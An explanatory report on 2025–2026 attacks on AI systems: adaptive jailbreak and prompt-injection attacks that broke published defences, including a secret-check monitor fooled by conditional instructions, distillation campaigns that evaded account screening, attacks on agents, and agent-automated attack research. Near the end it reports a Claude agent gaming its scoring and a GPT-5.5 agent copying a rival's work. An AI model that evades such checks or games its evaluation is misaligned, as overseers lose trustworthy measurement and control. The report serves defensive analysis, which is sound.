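In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published *The Attacker Moves Second*. They designed attacks for each of twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but most of the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. Several of the researchers had earlier broken the image defences of 2017 to 2020, and they judged that language-model defences were tested less well than image defences had been a decade before. Developers mostly reused fixed lists of old attacks or ran general-purpose attack programs without adapting them to the defence.

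The team used four kinds of attack. In the search attack, one language model writes candidate texts, a program tries them on the defended system, another model scores the results from 1 to 10, and the first model revises the most promising candidates. The reinforcement-learning attack is similar but also adjusts the attacking model's parameters so that it writes more texts like those that worked. The team used gradients against only one defence, because gradient attacks on text are still unreliable. The fourth attack was a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

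Nasr and colleagues sorted the defences into four families:

- **Prompting.** Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose sight of it. The search attack presented the harmful action as something the assistant had to do before it could carry out the request. Repeating the request did nothing to discourage that.
- **Training on known attacks.** StruQ trains a model to ignore instructions in the data. The attacking model learned to write text that looked like the developer's own instructions, and succeeded in every case. A related defence, MetaSecAlign, had reported a 2 percent success rate for attackers and fell to 96 percent of attacks. Image researchers had already found that training on a fixed set of attacks gives little protection against new ones.
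- **Filters.** Protect AI's detector is a small model that reads incoming text and flags suspected attacks. It passed a note that read like routine office policy. The detector can't tell whether such a note is genuine without knowing the office, and a stricter setting would block more ordinary documents.
- **Secret checks.** MELON runs the assistant a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the data. If the same tool calls appear in both runs, the data must have caused them. The search attack succeeded 76 percent of the time without knowing about the check. When it did know, it wrote instructions that applied only in the normal run, and success rose to 95 percent.

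The table gives AgentDojo results for assistants with no defence and with seven of the twelve defences. "Known attack" is a standard text that comes with the test.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, known attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | Ordinary tasks Gemini completed | GPT-5 Mini, search attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 69% |
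| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 81% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 49% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted the known attack every time, even with no defence, so testing a defence on that model with that attack would have given a perfect score whether or not the defence worked. The headline result is also weaker for GPT-5 Mini in the table, where the search attack's success rate stayed below 90 percent throughout and some defences lowered it. Nasr and colleagues expect that a bigger budget would raise those figures. The defences that helped most on Gemini also stopped it from doing much of its ordinary work.

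The human participants beat every challenge they faced, including 29 scenarios that the search attack also tried. The search attack succeeded in 69 percent of those. This comparison favours the people, because a scenario counted as beaten if any one of several hundred participants succeeded. Only one of the three people who tried all 29 did better than the search attack, succeeding in 75 percent.

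A defence that people can break may still make attacks harder. In the one task used to test MELON, the share of winning submissions against one version of Gemini fell from 11.1 to 0.4 percent with the defence in place. But in PromptGuard's task, the share against another version of Gemini rose from 9.3 to 23.8 percent. A detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so differences between the people who took part may explain much of the change in both cases.

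### What unlimited resources means

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence works at all, so they assumed an attacker with ample computing power, as cryptographers do. They consider a defence insecure if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. Their results therefore don't show that a petty criminal could break these systems, and they recommend filters to stop unsophisticated attacks.

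A foreign intelligence service fits the assumption much better, and it wouldn't need much computing power anyway. When the search attack succeeded, it typically took between 13 and 110 queries to find its first working text, depending on the model and defence.

Lack of feedback is a bigger obstacle. The search attack had access to the defended system's responses, including the filters' confidence scores. An enemy that plants a document for an assistant on a secret network may never learn what happened. It can rehearse on the public version of the same model with its best guess at the defences, and the 76 percent result against MELON suggests that a wrong guess may not reduce its chances of success much.

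### The arithmetic of persistence

If an attack has a chance p of working on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 2 percent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. The attacker has about an even chance after 35 attempts. Cutting p to 0.5 percent, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the late-2025 contest, still leaves a 39 percent chance over 100 attempts. A defence that stops 98 percent of attacks, though excellent against a single attempt, would therefore be poor against an enemy who can post a hundred documents online.

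Published results show that real attempts aren't independent. CAISI repeated each of five attacks 25 times. Later figures for Anthropic's models come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat (for Opus 4.6) and The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The table's fourth column applies the formula to the single-attempt success rate.

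| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five harmful goals | 57% | 25 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
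| Claude Opus 5, later Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are lower mainly because scenarios differ. Suppose an attack works 4 percent of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half. The average success rate is 2 percent for one attempt but only 49 percent after 100 attempts, because the attack still never works in half of the scenarios. Repeating a text that the model has already rejected in the same situation adds little to the success rate.

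The chance of success can also change between attempts. An attacker who sees the results can learn from failures, so the fiftieth attempt may be much better than the first. But a defender who notices a run of failed attacks can block the source or change the system. The simple formula is a fair guide to a few attempts and overstates the danger of many identical ones, but an attacker who adapts may exceed its estimate. A buyer should ask what the success rate is at the number of attempts an enemy could make, and whether the testers changed their attacks between attempts.

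### How the models of 2026 score

The newest models do better on tests that have stayed the same. The Space Lab reports that in Gray Swan's test, which uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0 percent against its successor, Opus 5. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0 percent. But these are existing attacks, and the January 2025 tests showed that a good score against existing attacks can fall sharply when somebody writes new ones.

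OpenAI has trained a model called GPT-Red to generate attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks and 3.77 percent of attacks hidden in content in August 2026. Cross writes that in October OpenAI reported failure rates of 0.01 percent on direct attacks and 2.87 percent on hidden ones for the model's successor, GPT-6 Sol. Hidden attacks remain harder to stop than direct ones, as they were in the 2025 contest.

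A security vendor's test gives less flattering results. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* adapts attacks seen in the wild to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and counts outcomes like data theft and ransomware. Some of its scores, at a medium setting of the models' reasoning effort, are:

| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
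| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable, and developers have one in showing that their models are safe. GPT-5.6 Sol's three scores, 3.77, 20.0 and 33.3 percent, come from different attacks, tasks and numbers of attempts, and none is the probability of a breach in actual use. The large gaps between models on a single test are more informative. GenAI.mil offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, so the choice of model, or even of version, could matter more than any of the add-on defences Nasr and colleagues tested.

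### Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if some attacks will always get through, a system's owner can limit what they achieve. A US government notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists measures that organisations have begun to use, including least privilege (giving a system only the access its task requires) and zero trust (checking each request, even from inside the network).

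Under least privilege, the analyst's assistant could read the forty reports but could not search other files or send anything, so the hidden paragraph could only spoil the summary. This is less convenient, because the analyst has to move files and send messages by hand, and much of an agent's value comes from doing those tasks. Somebody also has to set each agent's permissions and keep them up to date, which is a lot of work on a portal like GenAI.mil, where staff build their own agents.

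A stricter approach separates trusted from untrusted text. In a plan-then-execute design, such as CaMeL, the model decides which tools to use, and in what order, before it sees any outside material. For the analyst's request, the plan would be to open each report, summarise it and show the result. Sending a message isn't in the plan, so nothing in a report can make the assistant send one. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their tests because their attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. None of the twelve defences they tested could support such a strong claim. But the designs suit a limited range of tasks and make assistants noticeably less useful. An assistant can't plan in advance if the next step depends on what a document contains, as when an officer asks it to act on the requests in the morning's messages.

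With human approval, the assistant can propose any action but must wait for a person to approve risky ones. This works best for rare, serious actions. If the assistant asks too often, people may start approving without reading, and the delay uses up the time the assistant was supposed to save. A targeting cell that relies on Maven's pace has little time to spare. An attacker can also choose an action that looks normal. Dziemian and colleagues designed their harmful actions to fit the agent's current task, so a request to approve one might not look suspicious.

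Anthropic offers an automated alternative called Auto Mode, which scans incoming data for hidden instructions and uses a separate classifier to block dangerous actions. In tests of browser use, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7 percent of the time without these safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with them, The Decoder reports. That result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent. Added safeguards were less effective in the February 2026 tests of Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface, where they reduced attackers' success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 percent, according to VentureBeat.

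These measures all control the assistant's actions, but none ensures that its summary is accurate. If the hidden paragraph causes the assistant to leave out a warning, the assistant has not used a forbidden tool, departed from its plan or triggered a request for approval. To notice the omission, the analyst would have to check the summary against at least a sample of the reports, which means doing some of the work the assistant was meant to do.

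## 2016 to 2026: Copying a model by querying it

Model extraction means training a copy of a model on the model's recorded answers. Unlike a jailbreak or a prompt injection, which makes a model do something it shouldn't, extraction requires only ordinary answers, so it can succeed even when the model works as intended.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed this working against commercial services, run by Amazon and BigML, that sold predictions by the query. A linear model is the easiest to copy. Suppose a coastguard's model scores ships on two measurements, x₁ (hours with the tracking transmitter off) and x₂ (recent changes of flag):

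s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Someone who can query the model but doesn't know w₁, w₂ or b needs three questions:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Score returned | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −3 | b = −3 |
| (1, 0) | −1 | w₁ = −1 + 3 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | −2.5 | w₂ = −2.5 + 3 = 0.5 |

The attacker now has the whole model. If the model raises an alert for ships that score above zero, a smuggler who has changed flag twice can work out that the transmitter can stay off for up to an hour without triggering an alert. A model with n measurements has n + 1 unknowns, so n + 1 queries are enough if none repeats information from the others. Many services return a probability p instead of the score, but the attacker can convert it back with s = ln(p/(1 − p)).

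On Amazon's service, Tramèr and colleagues copied a model that read handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. The most demanding of the attacks they list, on a decision tree at BigML, took 4,013 queries. At $0.50 per 1,000 queries, Google's minimum price at the time, that would have cost about $2. (The victims were models that the researchers had trained in their own accounts.)

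One defence is to return only the label, such as "flag" or "clear", so the attacker has to search for the point where the answer changes. This took up to 100 times as many queries, but the copies still matched the originals on more than 99 percent of possible inputs for several kinds of model.

### What changes with a language model

Nobody can solve for billions of parameters this way, and a chatbot returns text rather than exact scores. The attacker settles for copying behaviour. Given recorded prompts x and replies y, the attacker adjusts the parameters φ of a "student" model to

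minimise over φ: the sum over recorded pairs of −log p(y | x; φ)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the "teacher" model's reply. Developers do the same calculation when they train on human-written answers. The student ends up with different parameters, and it resembles the teacher mainly on the kinds of task the attacker asked about. Step-by-step reasoning is especially valuable because it gives the student much more to imitate than a final answer does. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, so the student isn't limited to imitation.

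This technique is called distillation, and developers routinely use it on their own large models to make cheaper versions. American firms also commonly train their less advanced models this way, according to Mint's *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats*. Distillation is an attack when it is done without permission. Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, notes that most leading providers of closed models forbid it in their terms. However, the Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report from November 2026, states that distillation is not illegal.

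### The campaigns alleged in 2026

Three US developers made accusations in February 2026. OpenAI told a congressional committee that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was free-riding on its work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Lawfare reports that Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini but didn't name a culprit. Anthropic gave the most detailed account in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It accused Alibaba in a letter to senators in June, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers seven Chinese companies.

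All the figures below are Anthropic's. The June figure comes from eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

| Company | When | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | reported in February | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | reported in February | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | reported in February | over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |
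| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. The companies reached Claude through "transfer stations", proxy services that resell access through large pools of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic says it traced the companies through internet addresses, payment methods, request metadata and reports from other firms. It linked some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. When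 Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The attackers also adapted. One company sent more than 12,000 trial requests, trying a different way to get Claude to reveal its reasoning in each. Most failed, and the company built a larger campaign on those that worked.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' questions to Claude, passed off Claude's answers as their own models' and saved exchanges for training. The forwarding leaked secrets to an American company. One user, who Anthropic judges was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, loaded surveillance-camera data about one person into what appeared to be Moonshot's Kimi. DeepSeek's forwarding exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. Neither user had any obvious way to know which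 model was answering, and any ministry that reaches a model through an intermediary could face the same risk.

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI backed the general accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and thought the Chinese government probably knew. Some of the details are unreliable. The advisory dates DeepSeek's copying of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both models came out after that.

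### The replies

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless in fact and law. According to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry described distillation as a normal and neutral technique, pointed out that US companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and objected to the geographic restrictions in US user agreements. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese firms. Most of this defends distillation in general and does not address the alleged fake accounts and stolen credentials.

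Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Alibaba had not responded when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the June allegation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who saw the allegation as an attempt to stop competitors from catching up. Anthropic later accused SenseTime, too, of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Computer Weekly adds that US developers are themselves widely accused of training on other people's data without permission.

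The best independent evidence comes from Reuters, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The Straits Times reports that these describe researchers using US models to produce training material, companies building software to automate the process, and official encouragement to distil models for use in manufacturing. The documents make it hard to doubt that the practice is widespread, but they don't confirm the fraud or the numbers of exchanges, which are based on Anthropic's reading of its own logs. Metadata that matches a named researcher is good evidence of who was behind an account. The totals are less certain, because the same proxies carried several companies' requests along with those of ordinary users. Anthropic also has a stake in the argument, since it has long campaigned for export controls and says these cases justify them.

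### What a copy is worth to an enemy

A rival state's developers can gain capability from distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Nobody disputes that this can work, and the collection of answers is well documented, but sources disagree about how much of China's progress it explains. NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. The Brookings Institution, cited by Just Security, says more cautiously that it may partly explain how Chinese labs come close to US performance with far less computing power. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

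The military benefit is even less direct. The agencies warn that better Chinese models could strengthen military and cyberattack capabilities, according to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*. The closest case in Anthropic's account is Zhipu's. Its researchers turned public data on software vulnerabilities into hacking exercises and collected a US model's solutions before releasing a new model of their own. The surveillance cases are weaker evidence because Claude itself was answering. They show that security services want such models, but not that a copy helped them.

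Anthropic also argues that safeguards don't carry over to a copy. This is plausible, because the copy is trained on useful answers, which include few refusals, though its developer could train it to refuse afterwards.

An attacker can also use a copy to prepare attacks on the original, since attacks often transfer between models. Tramèr and colleagues pointed this out in 2016 for spam, malware and intrusion detectors. It remains hypothetical for the language models in the 2026 cases, where the allegations concern rival products and Anthropic describes no lab using a copy to rehearse attacks on Claude. A distilled chatbot may also be a poor stand-in. If the original's refusals didn't carry over, a jailbreak that works on the copy is little evidence that it would work on the original, and anyone with a grey-market account can practise on the original. Still, with a copy, nobody else logs the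 attempts and the attacker can compute gradients. The danger seems greater for narrow systems that outsiders can query, such as the ship-scoring model above, where a few queries reveal exactly what the system will miss.

### Why the defences also hit honest users

Rate limits cap how many requests an account can make. The campaign that Anthropic reported in June involved 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts over 45 days. That averages about 26 per account per day, which is unremarkable for someone who uses a chatbot at work. The accounts active on any given day were probably busier, because bans would have removed others. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from some 3,500 accounts, or one per account every 100 seconds around the clock. A limit could stop that, but it would also stop a customer running a coding agent overnight, and the attacker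 could respond by opening more accounts.

Account screening tries to prevent this by checking who customers are. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a supply chain for defeating these checks, with foreign phone numbers, forged identity documents and agents who recruit real people in poor countries to pass verification in person. Students, professors and programmers in China help pay for it because they want access to American models too. Bans work only briefly. When Anthropic shut down a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Some access comes through credentials stolen from legitimate companies, and blocking those credentials can interrupt the companies' work.

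Providers look for query patterns across accounts, because a request for expert data analysis is innocent unless it is one of tens of thousands that are nearly identical. The US advisory lists warning signs such as use without idle periods and new subscriptions that immediately reach their maximum, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Busy honest customers show some of the same signs. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It will flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and almost 100,000 honest ones.

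This makes one of the agencies' recommendations risky. They suggest that providers vary their answers to suspected distillers, limit the depth of reasoning, or switch them to a weaker model without telling them. A customer flagged by mistake would get worse help and might never find out. Distillers are more likely to notice because, according to the advisory, they test answer quality to detect such countermeasures.

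Providers can also make every answer less useful for training. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, and since Fable 5.1 new accounts on Anthropic's programming interface can't edit the material that precedes that reasoning. As a result, honest developers also see less of how the model reached an answer and have less freedom to rework a conversation. Stronger safeguards on one model may just lead copiers to target a less protected one. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up on extracting hacking skills from Fable and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another US company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

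Firms have reason to share intelligence, since each provider sees only part of a campaign spread over several. Sharing also carries risks, because the useful evidence is customer data and one firm's mistake could get an honest user banned everywhere. It also does little to stop attackers from obtaining conversations that other people have already had. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers direct attacks easier to stop than the purchase of transcripts from third parties, where the original requests came from genuine users doing their own work.

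Uren predicted in July that the grey market would adapt to anything short of cutting off everyone. But in November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported that Chinese developers were struggling as the US government and American AI companies clamped down on methods the developers had long relied on. The US government also tightened its chip rules that month, so it is hard to tell how much of their difficulty came from the defences against copying.

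## 2025 to 2026: AI agents become targets and find new attacks

The harm a hijacked agent can do depends on its tools and credentials. Tools such as email, a database or a command line let it change things outside the conversation, and its credentials determine which changes it can make. An agent generally works under its user's login or its own account, and the systems it contacts check only whether that account has permission, not who prompted the request.

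Memory makes an attack last longer. Many agents keep notes from one session to the next, and once a planted sentence gets into the notes, deleting the original document doesn't remove it. The agent may read the sentence again with each new task, so the attacker gets repeated attempts in different circumstances without planting anything else.

Attackers can also reach an agent through messages from other agents. Suppose one agent searches the web, a second summarises what it finds and a third sends out the result. The third agent never sees the web pages themselves, so if an instruction planted on one of them survives the summary, it looks like part of the job.

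Checking each action separately can miss an attack. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a coding agent made six routine edits to configuration files. Each edit was harmless alone, but together they removed a security check that new software had to pass.

### From one agent to many

A simple model borrowed from epidemics gives a rough idea of how a planted instruction spreads. Suppose a compromised agent's output reaches m other agents, and the instruction takes over each of them with probability q and travels on in its output. Each compromised agent then compromises, on average,

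R = m · q

others. If R is below 1, the spread dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − R) agents in total. If R is above 1, it can keep growing until it runs out of agents.

With 10 readers per agent and a 2 percent chance of success, R is 0.2 and an incident compromises 1.25 agents on average. With 100 readers and the same 2 percent, R is 2, so the number of newly compromised agents doubles at each step. The same model could therefore be safe enough in one team's workflow and unsafe in a large network.

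Many real agents share a model and its flaws, so they don't fail independently. A malicious instruction that works on one GenAI.mil agent may work on nearly all the others built on the same model. The published usage figures don't show how many GenAI.mil agents read one another's work.

A compromise can also spread without hidden text. If an AI tool can access many people's computers, an attacker who takes control of the tool may be able to access those computers too.

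### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance published its account on 3 November. The table follows that account, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* and The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026).

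| Date | What the attackers did | Reported part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| June | Infected a wallet engineer's computer through a tampered installer. Binance replaced the computer, but they had learned who worked on the wallets. | The engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool |
| September | Posed as recruiters and got a second engineer to download a malicious "assignment" onto his work computer | None |
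| 20 October | Took over the computers of the first engineer and a third one, and found a permission to deploy software on the first engineer's | They used an internal Binance AI tool |
| 29 October | Used stolen credentials to deploy a program that started the theft | None |

The attackers used the AI tool to get from a computer they had already infected to two more, one of which held the permission they needed. The tool had no reported part in the original break-in or in moving the money. According to The Tribune's *Binance reveals fake recruitment interviews, compromised AI tool used*, the money left through an internal service that signs transactions, outside the normal withdrawal process.

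The attackers used the tool for the theft, but they might have managed without it. They controlled a computer inside the company and knew which colleagues mattered. They had also got into the first engineer's previous computer in June by ordinary means.

Binance did not disclose what the tool was or how the attackers used it, according to HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* (the headline figure is presumably in Australian dollars). ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* refers to a flaw in the tool, but the statement it quotes mentions only "compromised internal AI tooling". The tool may not have been an agent. The attackers may have manipulated a language model, or they may have used the engineer's access to a program that could do too much. Only manipulating a model would be an adversarial attack in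 the sense used so far.

On 31 October, the FBI blamed the theft on North Korean activity it calls TraderTraitor. Its post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *FBI Blames North Korea For $6.3 Billion Binance Crypto Hack* (2026), covers the laundering of the money and does not mention an AI tool. IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026) adds that the FBI did not establish precisely how the attackers got in. The evidence for the tool's role is therefore Binance's own account, and a company that has lost $6 billion has some reason to stress how sophisticated the thieves were. Binance has promised an independent review. Kim Jong-un's sister called the FBI's claim a "grave political provocation", according to The Block.

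Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the only novelty was that the attackers could use the victim's own AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal said that no other step required a model, and called the hack the first large incident to raise the question publicly. Other experts criticised the controls around the tool more than the tool itself. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra pointed to what employees could download and run on work laptops. Liam Salsi of Talion Cyber Security found it "astounding" that a few laptops could set off such a large transaction. Salsi also asked what would happen if an operator of critical infrastructure had a similar arrangement, a question a ministry could ask about its own agents.

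Binance says it has rebuilt the tool and its access controls. Companies and blockchain networks froze about $2.85 billion, or 45 percent of the total, but nobody has published a full figure for how much Binance has recovered, according to The National's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026).

The thieves may have used AI themselves. Nick Carlsen of TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, thinks TraderTraitor's recent techniques suggest that it makes ample use of AI, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea’s hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills*. This is compatible with Segal's view, since hackers can use a model for steps that don't require one. But AI-assisted hacking threatens any network, even one without AI, and the defences against it are mostly ordinary computer security.

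### Claudini: an agent improves the search for attacks

In 2026 two research groups used agents to look for new attacks on AI systems. Both relied on a loop called autoresearch, in which an agent proposes an experiment, runs it, reads the result and tries again.

The first study, *Claudini* (2026), came from researchers at institutions including the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and Imperial College London. They gave an agent 33 published attack methods, the methods' past scores and a program that tested new methods with a fixed amount of computing. In most experiments the agent was Claude Opus 4.6. It wrote and rewrote the search programs that produce attack texts, rather than the texts themselves. Each main run included about a hundred experiments.

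The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that screens messages for other systems. The agent developed its methods on one harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published method got 47.5 percent of the requests past the filter, while the best methods from two separate agent runs got 75 and 80 percent. The researchers picked those two methods by their scores on the same 40 requests, which makes the agents' results look somewhat better than they are, though the published method was also the best of 33.

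In the other experiment, the agent developed attack methods by making three small models output random strings, a task with no harmful content. The researchers then tested these methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model trained to resist prompt injection. To succeed, an attack only had to make the model output one chosen word. The best agent-written methods succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best published method reached 82 percent even after automatic tuning. Nasr and colleagues had already broken a version of this defence with other attacks, so the new finding is that an agent could develop a better method using unrelated models.

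The agent's method carried over to the new model, but an attacker still needs that model's parameters to run it, which is not the case when altered images transfer between classifiers. The study therefore applies directly to open-weight models and much less to closed ones.

The agents had few new ideas and mostly combined and tuned old methods. They did much worse when they started with only one method instead of the whole library. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, did about as well as Claude, so an American developer couldn't prevent such work by restricting its own models.

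### Agent Hacks Agents: keeping the reason an attack worked

Mao and colleagues (July 2026) started from a problem that anyone who maintains a defence will face. A tester keeps a list of attacks that worked against an agent. If one of them fails after the developer updates the agent, the tester can't tell from the list whether the weakness is gone or the attack no longer fits the new version.

Their system therefore records why an attack works, what condition makes it possible and what evidence would prove the explanation wrong. It must commit to an explanation before designing the attack. It then runs the attack on an isolated copy of the target and marks the explanation as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. An explanation needs at least three confirmations, including a successful attack, before the system counts it. A separate agent audits the results every ten rounds. Removing this auditor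 lowered the success rate during the search only slightly, from 74.00 to 72.46 percent, but lowered success on new cases by 17.78 points. A high score during a search is therefore weak evidence that the tester has learned something reusable.

The attacking system targeted two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each running three Chinese models in turn. Each combination faced three sets of test scenarios, making 18 settings. The attacking system ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 and could not see the target models' internals or private instructions. It produced 117 explanations in eight families, some common to both agents and others specific to certain settings.

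The researchers then allowed only one attack per new case. Attacks based on the explanations succeeded 47.0 percent of the time, compared with 32.8 percent for AutoRISE, the strongest of five earlier automated methods. The table averages the published results over both agents and all three models.

| Scenarios | Agent Hacks Agents | AutoRISE | Replaying published attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard: harmful requests typed by the user | 76% | 54% | 60% |
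| AgentDyn: instructions hidden in data | 23% | 6% | 8% |
| DTap: both kinds | 42% | 38% | 43% |
| Average | 47% | 33% | 37% |

The improvement looks smaller when compared with the last column. Replaying the attacks that came with the tests beat AutoRISE, and on DTap it did slightly better than the new system. The comparison with AutoRISE is also uneven because the earlier methods searched with a different model, Qwen-3.7-Max, so some of the gain may come from the model. The result on hidden instructions is the most relevant to national security AI, since an outside enemy is more likely to plant a document than to log in. There the success rate was nearly triple that of replayed attacks, though from a low base.

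According to Mao and colleagues, the explanations carried over to other models, scenarios and agent software, and combining related ones produced stronger attacks in two of the three sets of scenarios. The explanations also helped with defence, as patches aimed at the conditions behind the attacks cut the attack success rate on AgentHazard by 41.11 points, 14.44 more than the best general-purpose defence. By the standard that Athalye and colleagues set for image defences, someone who knows the patches should then try new attacks on the patched agents.

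None of this work tested Claude, GPT or the models on GenAI.mil as targets. The coding agents used software from Anthropic and OpenAI but ran on other developers' models.

### Will attacks now improve faster?

Searching for attacks now takes few resources. *Claudini* allowed 3 × 10¹⁷ calculations for each final attack on the safety filter, which would take about 17 minutes on one processor sustaining 300 trillion a second. Mao and colleagues needed only 28 to 100 trial attacks per setting, about 1,200 in total. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. That conclusion looks less secure now, although *Claudini* cites an earlier benchmark in which the best agents had only 21 percent success against real image defences.

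The searches also build on their own results, up to a point. They can run for long stretches without people, but somebody still has to check what they find. Late in one *Claudini* run, Claude ran out of real improvements and began to game the scoring, for instance by breaking the length limit on its attacks. This improved its reported results but not its attacks on new requests. In another run, a GPT-5.5 agent looked at a rival agent's work and tried to copy it, and the researchers had to stop and rewind the experiment.

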